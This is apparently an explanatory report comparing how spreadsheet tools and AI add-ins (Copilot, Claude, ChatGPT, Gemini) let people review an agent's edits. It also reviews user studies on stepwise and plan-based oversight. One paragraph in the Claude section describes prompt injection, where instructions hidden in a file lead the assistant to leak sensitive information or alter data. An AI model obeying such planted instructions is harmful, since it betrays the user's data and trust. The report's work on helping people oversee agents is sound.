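| Cells | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| E2:E5 | Final fourth-quarter figures | Entered value |
| F2:F4, E6 and F6 | Results that depend on those figures | Calculated value |
| F5 | =SUM(B5:D5) corrected to =SUM(B5:E5) | Formula |

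The colours separate edits from their consequences, so a reviewer can start with the four new figures and the corrected formula. The old formula in F5 left out the fourth quarter, so the new figure in E5 couldn't have changed its result. If nobody had corrected the formula, F5 would have stayed the same while the sums above it turned blue-green. The only sign of the error would have been an uncoloured cell in a coloured column, and a list of differences wouldn't include that cell.

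Users of Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare can choose which types of change to display, such as formulas, macros or cell formats. One option, "SysGen Formulas", covers formulas that Excel itself adjusted, for example after someone deleted a row. Microsoft's *Office 2013 Spreadsheet Compare* explains that "SysGen" stands for "system generated". The program lists these adjusted formulas separately from the ones a user changed. It has another category for adjustments that end in an error, such as the #REF! that appears when someone deletes a sheet that a formula refers to.

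Hiding all system-generated formula changes removes the false alarms that moved cells cause, but it is risky. Suppose someone deletes East's row from the original budget. Excel shortens the total's range from F2:F4 to F2:F3, and the total drops from 230 to 180. By Microsoft's definition, that formula change is system generated, although it alters what the total covers. A reviewer who hides such changes should at least keep calculated values switched on so the lower total still appears.

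Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare* describes no way to see an editor's name, although it presents the program as an answer to the question "Who changed this?" The program includes hidden sheets in the comparison, exports its results to an Excel file, and compares the code of macros (small programs stored in the workbook). Microsoft's help doesn't explain how the program aligns rows or mention any way to trace a changed result to the edit that caused it. Microsoft's companion add-in, Inquire, shows links between cells.

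### Edit histories in Excel and Google Sheets

Excel's Show Changes feature records edits as people make them, so it can show who made each one. A pane beside the sheet lists these edits, newest first. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry shows who changed what, where and when, and the pane also shows the cell's previous value. The history goes back up to 365 days, and users can limit it to one sheet or range. Bulk edits appear as a single card, which users have to open to see the individual changes.

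According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the Show Changes pane shows edits to values and formulas, including moving, sorting, inserting and deleting cells, but not changes to formatting or charts, PivotTable operations, or hiding and filtering. Microsoft doesn't mention recalculated results there, but the feature records what people do to cells, so it presumably omits them. If so, a reviewer would see that someone had cut the tax rate in B8, but not that the after-tax figure in B9 had risen.

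Excel's record of changes is least reliable when software has made the edits. Microsoft warns that the previous value may be missing if someone changed a cell through an add-in or a macro. Claude and ChatGPT both work in Excel as add-ins, so a reviewer might see that F3 now contains 80 but not that it used to contain a formula. Even more of the record could be lost if an agent edits a copy of the file with program code, because Excel may clear the Changes pane when someone uploads or replaces the file. Older versions of the workbook may still be available in Version History, which is separate from the pane.

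In Google Sheets, a user can right-click a cell and choose "Show edit history" to see who last edited it, when, and its previous and current values. Arrows lead back through earlier edits. According to Google's *View the edit history of a cell in Sheets* (2019), changing =A1+B1 to =A1+C5 counts as an edit, but the history may omit changes made by a formula, formatting changes, and added or deleted rows. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* still lists these omissions and adds that restoring an older version of a spreadsheet clears the cell history from before the restore.

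This makes cell history much better for checking a suspicious cell than for finding one. If the budget's total drops overnight because somebody mistyped one of South's quarterly figures, the history of F5 will show nothing new. The reader has to trace the change back through F3 to the quarterly figures, right-clicking one cell at a time.

Google Sheets also has a version history, which displays earlier states of the whole sheet and highlights the changed cells. Since September 2025, it has shown only the rows that contain changed cells unless the reader selects "Show unmodified rows". Google's *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets* (2025) presents this as a way to find relevant edits faster, which it probably is in a sheet with 5,000 rows and three edits. But a reader who sees a changed row without its neighbours can't tell whether it breaks a pattern.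 The view also hides any formula that somebody should have changed but didn't, unless it shares a row with a changed cell.

Google Sheets sometimes merges revisions, which could combine an agent's edits with a colleague's. To prevent this, a user can name a version just before giving the agent its task. Each spreadsheet can have up to 15 named versions.

### Copilot in Excel

In 2026 Microsoft added ways to review Copilot's work before, during and after an edit.

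Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) describes an optional plan mode in which Copilot outlines its steps and the data it may use, and the user can adjust the plan before anything changes. For the West edit, the plan might be to insert a row below East, fill in four quarters and add a sum. A careful user could notice that the plan doesn't mention the total. But if Copilot replaced the formula in F3 with 80 without planning to, the plan wouldn't show it.

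During an edit, Copilot highlights its changes on the grid and marks the tabs of changed sheets in green. These marks disappear when Copilot's turn ends, so a colleague who opens the workbook later can't see them.

Copilot's highlighting in Excel seems to show where Copilot is working, without asking for approval. In Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates* (2026), the Excel trainer Chris Menard describes the highlighting as a preview. Menard asked for two calculations and some conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values, but Copilot applied only the formatting. When Menard asked again for the calculations, a purple highlight appeared over two new columns before Copilot finished them. Microsoft's announcement mentions highlighted changes but no preview, and neither source describes a button for rejecting the changes.

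Excel's main record of past edits is Show Changes. Since May 2026, its cards in Excel for the web have shown a Copilot icon when someone used Copilot to make the change, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's announcement. The icon helps a reviewer distinguish a colleague's AI edits from those the colleague typed.

Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) lists a further change for Insiders, the users who test features early. Show Changes now groups Copilot's edits into summary cards, so people don't have to check them one at a time. This should save time on a large edit but could make a stray change easier to miss. If a card described the West edit as "added a region", a reviewer would have to open the card to see the overwritten formula in F3.

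Users can also ask Copilot about the history. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests questions such as who changed the values on a sheet and what Copilot has changed. Copilot answers from the tracked history, which is better than an agent's memory of its own work. But it can't report changes that the history omits, and its summary might leave out an edit that the history includes. *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026) adds that Copilot can help undo specific edits or restore formulas by returning the workbook to an earlier state.

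Users can choose among individual changes in one kind of task, data cleaning. In October Microsoft released a skill that looks for problems such as duplicate values, inconsistent dates and numbers stored as text. It explains each problem and proposes corrections, and the user selects which ones to apply, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026). For edits in general, Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* recommends undoing unwanted changes or going back to an earlier version. It also suggests turning off AutoSave before experimenting, so that Excel doesn't save Copilot's changes automatically.

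### Claude for Excel

The October 2025 version of Anthropic's help page *Claude for Excel* said that Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments, and that users can reverse its changes with Excel's standard undo function. A later version repeated this and described an optional "Claude Log" sheet, in which Claude records what it did in each turn.

Anthropic's documentation no longer mentions highlighting, the log sheet or undo, but the product page, *Claude for Microsoft 365*, still lists "highlighted cells in Excel" as a way to review edits. Claude may well still highlight its changes, since the documentation has no notice that the feature was removed. Users can test it on a copy of the workbook before relying on it.

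Undo probably still works too, because Excel began supporting it for third-party web add-ins in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (2025). The vendor also promises on the product page that nothing is saved until the user approves it. It's hard to see how an add-in could guarantee this with AutoSave on, because Excel itself would save the changes.

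The current documentation describes cell citations, which are links in Claude's answers to the cells they mention. A user can ask how Claude arrived at an explanation of a number, or how the workbook calculates it, and follow the links. For the budget, an explanation of the after-tax figure should lead to the total in F6 and from there to F2:F4. A user who followed the links would have a good chance of noticing that the range stops at East, but they would first have to think to ask.

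Claude also warns the user before overwriting existing data. This could catch the 80 in F3, but only if a formula counts as data, which Anthropic doesn't specify. The warning wouldn't help with the total, because nothing there is overwritten.

Finally, Claude asks for confirmation before a risky operation. The earlier help page listed the Excel functions that trigger this, including WEBSERVICE, which fetches data from the internet, INDIRECT, and functions that run code or open files. These confirmations protect against attacks much more than against ordinary mistakes. The main danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the AI in a file. Anthropic found in tests that such instructions could make Claude leak sensitive information or alter important data. Neither SUM nor a typed 80 is on the list, so the West edit wouldn't trigger a confirmation for a risky function.

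Anthropic advises users to start with a trusted copy of the workbook before asking for wide-ranging edits, and to always review the changes. It doesn't recommend Claude for audit-critical calculations unless somebody verifies them.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

With ChatGPT, much of the review depends on what the user asks for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* recommends asking for a plan before a big edit that lists the exact sheets and ranges ChatGPT will modify. It also suggests asking afterwards for a list of exactly what changed. OpenAI tells users to check formulas and changed cells but doesn't explain whether ChatGPT marks those cells. OpenAI's page for the add-in in Microsoft's store, *ChatGPT*, lists reviewing changed cells as a feature and warns that ChatGPT may edit or delete content unintentionally.

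ChatGPT's list contains the changes it reports making, not the results of comparing two versions, so it could omit F3 if the agent overwrote that cell unintentionally. OpenAI also recommends duplicating the file before important work so that the user can go back to it. A reviewer can compare the duplicate with the edited workbook to check whether ChatGPT's list is complete.

In Google Sheets, Google's assistant Gemini shows an "Action preview card" with details of proposed actions such as inserting a row or filling a range, and the user clicks Apply to accept them. According to Google, an Undo button then remains available until the user makes further changes. Typing a test figure into the sheet would presumably count as a further change, so a reviewer who tries a few inputs before deciding whether to keep the result could lose the button.

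For larger jobs, such as building or editing a whole spreadsheet, Gemini first constructs a plan for the user to approve, as Google (2026) announced in April. Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* tells users to review the plan and an outline of the sheet, and to press a stop button to cancel, but it doesn't mention any display of the cells that Gemini changed. The user therefore approves a description of the work and must use version history to inspect the result.

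Google also documents a limitation that resembles the 80 in F3. When a user inserts a Gemini-generated chart, Sheets puts it on a new tab with its own data. The chart updates when that data changes, but not when the original data does. A chart that was correct when Gemini made it can therefore go out of date without anyone editing it.

### The documented features compared

In the table below, "not described" means the documentation discussed above doesn't mention the feature, though the tool may still have it. "Range change" means someone has edited a range in a formula, not that a range has become too short.

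| Tool | Old and new formula | Range change | Downstream values | Author | Accept or reject | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet Compare | Yes | Yes, as a formula change | Yes, in blue-green | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Excel Show Changes | Yes, but old contents may be missing | Yes, as a formula edit | Not described | Yes | Not described | Through Version History |
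| Google cell history | Yes, one cell at a time | Yes, as a formula edit | May not appear | Yes | Not described | Through version history |
| Google version history | By opening each version | By opening each version | Not described | Yes | Not described | Restores a whole version |
| Copilot in Excel | Through Show Changes | Through Show Changes | Not described | Copilot icon in Show Changes | Plan beforehand, individual fixes when cleaning data | Yes |
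| Claude for Excel | Not described, though older help promises highlights and comments | Not described | On request | Not described | Warning before overwriting, confirmation of risky operations | In older help |
| ChatGPT | On request, in a list of changes | On request, in a list of changes | Not described | Not described | Plan on request | By keeping a copy |
| Gemini in Sheets | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Apply button or approval of a plan | Until further changes |

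Most of the AI tools' controls come before the edit, as plans, previews and warnings, while the older tools mainly show what changed afterwards. A reviewer can use both, for instance by approving Copilot's plan and then running Spreadsheet Compare on the files from before and after the edit.

Downstream values get the least attention. Of these tools, only Spreadsheet Compare has a documented colour for changed results. A user can ask Claude to change an assumption and show the effect on a result, but has to name that result. The answer may leave out an affected figure on another sheet that the user has forgotten about.

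### The West edit in each view

The table below shows how the West edit would probably look in each tool. The entries are inferred from the documented features, not from testing the software. They assume that the agent made the edit, with its two faults, in the program concerned.

| View | 80 in F3 | Total that omits West |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet Compare | Listed | Not listed if the rows align |
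| Excel Show Changes | Listed, perhaps without the old formula | Not listed |
| Google cell history | Visible if the reviewer checks F3 | Not visible |
| Google condensed version history | Row 3 shown | Row 6 probably hidden |
| Copilot's highlights | Marked until the turn ends | Not marked |
| Plan from any of the agents | Visible only if the agent planned it | The plan may not mention the total |
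| Claude's overwrite warning | Possible | No warning |
| ChatGPT's list of changes | Depends on ChatGPT | Depends on ChatGPT |

Spreadsheet Compare would probably make the 80 easiest to find, if it recognises the inserted row. It should list the after-tax formula, whose references Excel rewrote, under system-generated changes. The reviewer could then hide that category, leaving only West's row and F3.

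The comparison tool's colour for calculated values wouldn't help with the total, because neither the total nor the after-tax figure has changed. Google's condensed history could hide the total's row and make the total harder to check, although Google doesn't specify whether a row that has only moved counts as modified.

A plan may help prevent the error. If the user reads "insert a row below East" and knows the budget well enough to ask whether the total will include the new row, the agent can correct the range at the same time. None of the documentation describes an automatic check for totals that should have grown, or a test that changes an input in both versions and compares the results.

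The views would be more useful if someone then repaired the total by changing =SUM(F2:F4) to =SUM(F2:F5). This is an ordinary formula edit, so Show Changes and Google's cell history should both record it. The after-tax figure would also rise, and Spreadsheet Compare should mark it as a changed result. Google's cell history for that cell might show nothing, because nobody edited its formula.

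## User studies of reviewing an AI agent's edits

The closest thing to a test of whether a better display helps people catch an agent's mistakes is an April 2026 study by Sabouri and colleagues. They tested PISTA, an Excel agent they built for stepwise review, in which the user checks each edit before the agent makes the next. The usual alternative is after-the-fact review, in which the user checks the edits after the agent has made them all. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that oversight depends more on people taking part in the agent's decisions than on better ways of reviewing finished work. Their experiment gives some good reasons to like PISTA, but it can't support that conclusion because no participant had a good way of reviewing finished work.

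### What highlighting left out

Before designing PISTA, the researchers watched eight people use a simpler prototype to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse, given its current stock and rate of sales. The prototype's agent made a plan and carried it out one step at a time, waiting for the user to click before continuing. After each step it described what it had done and highlighted every affected cell, and the user could ask for a correction in ordinary language.

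Participants liked seeing the work in steps, but four of the eight pointed out that the highlighting didn't show how the values were calculated. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but that was impractical for a large range. Two suggested showing the formulas, references and dependencies straight away, so that they could check how the agent had calculated the values and which other cells its changes had affected. In the West edit, a highlight on F3 would likewise draw attention to the 80, which is the right number, but wouldn't show that it had replaced a formula.

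Five of the eight participants were also reluctant to correct a step, because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps and the prototype had no way to go back. All eight wanted something like a "second pair of eyes", since they often didn't know what to question.

### How PISTA works

PISTA opens in a panel beside the sheet. Before it starts, it lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to settle first, such as how to treat missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder or rewrite the items.

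The agent then works in steps. Sabouri and colleagues had to choose how large a step should be, because small steps were tedious to approve and large ones were hard to check. PISTA stops when it changes data or a calculation, or when it makes a choice that affects later steps, such as using a pivot table instead of formulas. It includes the minor operations needed for that change in the same step.

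At each stop, the panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the range it reads and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees one formula instead of 500 highlights. The researchers call this a "semantic diff", which is similar to the comparison by formula blocks described earlier.

The user can ask about a step, using suggested questions if needed, or request a correction to that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA keeps the original sequence and creates a branch that redoes those steps from the corrected point. The user can switch between the two results.

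Suppose a user asks the agent to add West to the budget and then show each region's share of the total in column G. PISTA would stop after the first step and show the new row and its formula, =SUM(B5:E5). If the user noticed that the total was still 230, they could ask for a correction before the agent calculated any shares. If they noticed only after the shares were in place, they could return to the first step, correct it, and get a new branch with new shares.

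### The comparison with 16 users

The second study had 16 participants aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent that lacked PISTA's features. That version edited the workbook directly and then wrote a summary. The tasks included both writing formulas and cleaning up data. One required participants to look up probabilities on another sheet, calculate weighted revenue and remove duplicates. Each task had five requirements and was meant to take about 15 minutes.

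| Average | PISTA | Agent with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The first row matters most to anyone responsible for the workbook, and it shows almost no difference. Each task had five requirements, so 0.03 is about 0.15 of a requirement per person. Whichever agent they used, people finished with about half of the requirements unmet.

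The second row looks better for PISTA, but the difference is 34 issues against 28, with 16 sessions in each condition, and the paper doesn't report that it is statistically significant. The count also includes issues that the tool detected. More seriously, it doesn't show what share of the mistakes people found. The agent made the mistakes as it worked, so one condition may have had more to find. If the sessions with PISTA contained four mistakes on average and the others three, people would have found 53% with PISTA and 58% without it.

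The strongest result came from participants' own explanations. After each task, they said aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned details such as a step, a formula, a specific cell or the reason for a change. People who had used PISTA mentioned these details more often, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). They had just read an explanation of every step, so some of the difference may come from memory. Still, someone who can explain a formula is better able to defend it to a colleague or notice when it stops being suitable.

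The number of prompts is less clear. People sent an average of 4.00 to the agent with a summary, but the paper gives both 3.18 and 2.19 for PISTA without explaining why. A total of 35 prompts would give 3.18 if divided by 11 people and 2.19 if divided by 16. The lower figure seems safer, since the significance test beside it covers all 16 participants. But this is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the statistic reported for prompt length looks too large for so few prompts. By either figure, people sent fewer prompts with PISTA, which is unsurprising because they could use a button for some of the things they would otherwise have to prompt for.

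Fifteen of the 16 participants used branches and ten used the explanations, but only six used the display of formulas and ranges, which people in the first study had asked for. This fits poorly with Sabouri and colleagues' claim that seeing formulas was what made checking manageable. Some participants may have read a formula in the panel without the software counting it as use. If not, most people worked without the feature that matters most for finding a short range.

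### Taking part or seeing more

PISTA showed users more information about each edit and showed it earlier. The experiment can't separate these two effects because people in the other condition got only a summary and had to inspect cells such as F3 themselves to see what had changed. A comparison of the old and new workbooks could have shown them the same formulas, ranges and explanations after the agent had finished.

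Participants described problems they thought they would otherwise have missed. One said PISTA's walkthrough showed a decision about conditional formatting that they wouldn't have thought to check. Several credited the list of decisions that PISTA shows before it starts. These comments are good evidence that a summary leaves things out, but they aren't evidence about after-the-fact review in general.

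A little evidence suggests that breaking work into steps can help even when people read the steps afterwards. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI analyses of sales data. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people who read an ordinary explanation noticed this, compared with eight of the nine who read clearly separated steps. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and the steps made no substantial difference to whether people found other flaws. When Virk and Liu added alternative methods to each step, only four of nine people noticed the pricing flaw.

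Their participants were also much better at criticising what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. In one task the AI should have added more variables to help predict sales, and none of the first ten people named a missing one. Stepwise review has this problem too. When the agent adds West, no step edits the total, so PISTA would not stop to show the total's formula. The user might notice the unchanged 230 on the sheet, but they could notice it just as well afterwards.

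An error is sometimes easier to notice after a later step. Sabouri and colleagues argue that errors which are clear at the step where they occur disappear into the finished result, and that must be true of some errors. But in the request for each region's share, if the total still leaves out West, the four shares in column G come to 43.5%, 34.8%, 21.7% and 17.4%. They add up to 117.4%, which makes the mistake from the first step obvious in the second.

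A formula can also become wrong after the user approves it. Suppose the agent is building the budget from scratch and writes =SUM(F2:F4) for the total, which the user correctly approves because there are three regions. The agent then inserts West below East, and the total leaves out West even though nobody has edited the formula. Someone who has approved every step still needs to check the finished workbook.

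The better argument for stepwise review is that a user who corrects the second step of ten can stop the other eight from building on the mistake. With the summary-only agent, people were reluctant to ask for corrections because they feared it would redo everything and break parts that already worked. PISTA let them correct one step, in about half as many words. An after-the-fact comparison could similarly let the reviewer select a changed block and ask for a correction to it alone, but the agent would also have to redo any edits that depended on that block.

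A drawback of stepwise review is that the user has to be present. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TableTalk*, tested an agent that builds a new spreadsheet in small increments and offers three possible next steps each time. In their study of 20 people, other users were 2.3 times more likely to prefer the resulting spreadsheets to those from a baseline agent. They still recommend letting users turn off the controls for accepting each action, while keeping the controls for stopping and undoing always available. Their study concerned the quality of new spreadsheets, not the detection of errors, but it suggests that people can benefit from working in increments without wanting to approve each one.

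### Trusting more and checking less

Participants said they trusted PISTA more than the other agent. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, which they considered a big advantage at work. Sabouri and colleagues present the extra trust as something people earned by taking part. That description better fits another participant, who checked the results by hand and still trusted PISTA more.

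The first participant may have been right to check less, since someone who has read each formula as it was entered doesn't need to read them all again. But greater trust is justified only if the workbook is more likely to be correct, and the workbooks made with PISTA met about as many requirements on average as the others. The researchers didn't measure what this participant skipped or whether it contained errors, so the participant may have been either efficient or overconfident.

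In the experiment by Mukhtar and colleagues, people relied too much on highlighted cells unless they got explicit warnings, which is a reason to worry about the second possibility. PISTA could give a similar warning after its last step by listing any formulas near the edits that it had not shown the user in any step. For the West edit, the list would include the total.

### Approving a plan

Another way to involve the user is to agree on a plan before the agent edits anything. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft compared a prototype plan mode with the same agent working without a plan. They tested it with 24 people in February 2026, and the results helped shape the plan mode now in Copilot. In the prototype, the agent asked clarifying questions and then displayed a short plan, which users could edit in its own pane, discuss in the chat or carry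 out in part. Each person did two similar tasks, one in each mode. Half made a personal budget and a schedule, and the others used large tables to choose a holiday and a film.

| Average per task | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |

With a plan, people told the agent what they wanted earlier. They refined the result less but spent longer overall. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of the requirements they gave it. Without a plan, people gave over 41% of their requirements only after the agent had edited the workbook.

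Participants paid much less attention to the plan itself. Only ten of the 24 changed the first version at all, and only two edited it in the pane, although 14 liked being able to. Most also preferred working with a plan. Kumar and colleagues infer from this that controls have value even when nobody uses them, and mention an earlier study of data-analysis notebooks in which extra controls made people feel more in control without improving their performance. This is a limited benefit for someone who has to sign off a budget, since they can feel in control while the numbers are still wrong.

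The finished workbooks were similar in both modes. The researchers compared the sheets, tables, charts and kinds of information in new workbooks, and the columns people used for sorting and filtering in the analyses. They didn't report whether the formulas were correct, so we can't conclude much about errors from the similarity. The tasks also had no single right answer, which suited a study of planning but would make mistakes hard to score.

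Users can't verify formulas by approving a plan, because the agent hasn't written them yet. A plan might say "Add up the annual sales of all regions", which is what the user wants. The agent could then write =SUM(F2:F5) or, wrongly, =SUM(F2:F4). Kumar and colleagues told their agent to write plans of at most seven one-sentence steps and to leave out low-level details. Such plans are easy to read, but they omit details like where a range ends. A longer plan could include every formula, but the user would still have to check that the agent wrote those formulas and changed nothing else.

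A plan is a good way to expose a misunderstanding. A question such as "Should the total include West?" would settle the matter before the agent edits anything. Afterwards, the reviewer can check the edits against the plan. A tool that sorted edits by step could group the six cells in West's row under their step and show the 80 in F3 separately as unplanned, because it matches no step.

### Checking generated formulas in 2023

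Two studies from 2023 looked more closely at how people check an AI's calculations. The models they used are long out of date, but people's habits have probably changed less.

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a software company check analyses by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, a feature that answered questions about data by writing and running Python. Participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. In 41 of 52 checks, they started with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. On 17 of the 31 occasions when they had noticed a problem but not yet confirmed it, they turned next to the data to see whether the numbers made sense.

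This suggests that a reviewer should be able to go from a changed formula to its inputs and results without hunting for them. It also shows a risk in putting an explanation beside every edit. One task was to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI counted units when it should have counted distinct products. One participant worked out the expected answer from the AI's explanation and code, found that it matched the result, and declared the result correct. The check was circular because the explanation contained the same misunderstanding as the result. PISTA's explanations could mislead people in the same way, because the agent that writes the formula also explains it.

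Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *COLDECO*, tried to make the calculation itself easier to inspect. Their Excel add-in, ColDeco, takes a column that an AI has calculated and splits the work into helper columns, each showing one intermediate result. For example, if the AI builds initials from first, middle and last names, one helper column shows the first two initials joined together and another shows the last. For anybody without a middle name, the first helper column is empty, so the user can see where the calculation fails. ColDeco also groups rows that behave alike and shows one example from each group, such as a person with a middle name and a person without one.

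The researchers asked 24 people to judge four calculated columns, two correct and two with faults in a few rows, and allowed up to seven minutes for each column.

| | Right | Wrong | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct columns | 43 | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| Faulty columns | 20 | 12 | 16 |

People therefore judged 43 of the 48 correct columns accurately, but only 20 of the 48 faulty ones. The faulty columns were also more complicated, which may explain part of the difference. Ferdowsi and colleagues give a "tentative yes" on whether ColDeco lets people diagnose such columns correctly, and attribute the poor results to the time limit. That seems generous, since even among the 32 judgements that people finished in time, 12 were wrong.

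The helper columns didn't produce a significant improvement. On one of the faulty columns, two of the 12 people with them got the answer right, compared with seven of the 12 without them. The difference could be chance, but the faulty part was deep inside a chain of conditions, and people had to split the calculation four times to reach it. Participants still rated seeing the intermediate values 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. PISTA and plan mode also did better in people's opinions than in their finished workbooks, so ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors.

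ColDeco's grouped rows may be useful for long tables. *Co-audit* (2023), a paper on tools for double-checking AI output, presents them as a quick way to find rows that need inspection. In the experiment, several people didn't understand how ColDeco had formed the groups and preferred to look through the table themselves. A label such as "rows with no middle name" would probably have helped.

### A visual version history

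An older study, *SheetGit* (Moreira, 2016), compared two ways of showing changes after the fact. Its Excel add-in, also called SheetGit, draws the versions of a workbook as a tree. When the user moves a slider from one version to the next, the add-in shows the differences in the sheet one at a time, whereas Spreadsheet Compare lists them all at once. Eighteen first-year computing students, nine per tool, worked on two workbooks. They had to find and correct an error introduced in a recent version, then merge two versions that had developed separately.

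| Task | Spreadsheet Compare | SheetGit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error, grades workbook | 244 seconds | 222 seconds | 0.68 |
| Correct an error, markets workbook | 224 seconds | 169 seconds | 0.12 |
| Merge versions, grades workbook | 361 seconds | 99 seconds | 0.001 |
| Merge versions, markets workbook | 323 seconds | 95 seconds | 0.004 |

SheetGit made merging more than three times as fast, mainly because it did part of the work itself and pointed out conflicting cells. It didn't significantly speed up finding and correcting an error, and the students made too few mistakes for a useful comparison of accuracy. The study therefore provides no good evidence that seeing changes one by one is better than seeing the whole list, although with groups of nine, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The students also knew there was an error to find, whereas someone reviewing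 an agent's work usually doesn't know whether there is one.

The tree caused a new kind of mistake. Some students corrected the error properly, but in the old version where it had first appeared, so their workbook lacked all the later changes. In *Get Your Spreadsheets Under (Version) Control*, Macedo, Moreira and colleagues suggest warning users who start to edit an old version. PISTA's branches might need a similar warning, since a user who switches between them to compare results could continue from the wrong one.

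### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares good after-the-fact review with stepwise review on the same known errors. An experiment could do this by recording an agent's edits once, including seeded errors, and showing each participant that recording in one of four ways.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent's description of its work | At the end |
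| Highlighted cells | The summary, with every edited cell coloured | At the end |
| Grouped formula comparison | Old and new formulas for each block, with ranges and explanations | At the end |
| Stepwise review | The same formulas, ranges and explanations | After each step |

The last two displays must contain the same information so that any difference in results between them would come from the timing, which is what Sabouri and colleagues need to show. Comparing the first and third would show how much a better display helps without any participation.

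The errors should resemble ones that agents make, such as an overwritten formula, a range that misses a new row, and a formula copied consistently across a row but with the wrong numerator, as happened in one of the benchmark tasks. The recording should also include a misread request with a plausible explanation. Some correct edits, such as a deliberate break in a formula block, should look odd, and some workbooks should have no errors. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by reporting everything that looked unusual.

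In the first round, participants should only mark errors, not repair them. If people in the stepwise group could correct the second step, the later steps would change and the groups would no longer be reviewing the same edits. But banning repairs removes the main advantage of stepwise review, so in a second round everyone should be able to make corrections with the agent's help, and researchers should score the finished workbooks. The scoring should include changing an input and checking the results, because a hard-coded 80 looks correct until then.

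The experiment would need many more people than PISTA's 16. Suppose 50% of people using one display find a particular error and 70% of those using another display do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 93 people per display, or 372 in all. They would need fewer if they averaged over several errors per person, but they would learn less about each kind of error.

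For each display, a study should report the share of errors found, the number of correct cells reported as wrong, and the time taken. The time for the stepwise group has to include waiting for the agent, since the reviewer can't leave. If stepwise review found more errors but took twice as long as the grouped comparison, a fair test would compare it with two people who use the grouped comparison separately and combine their lists of errors.
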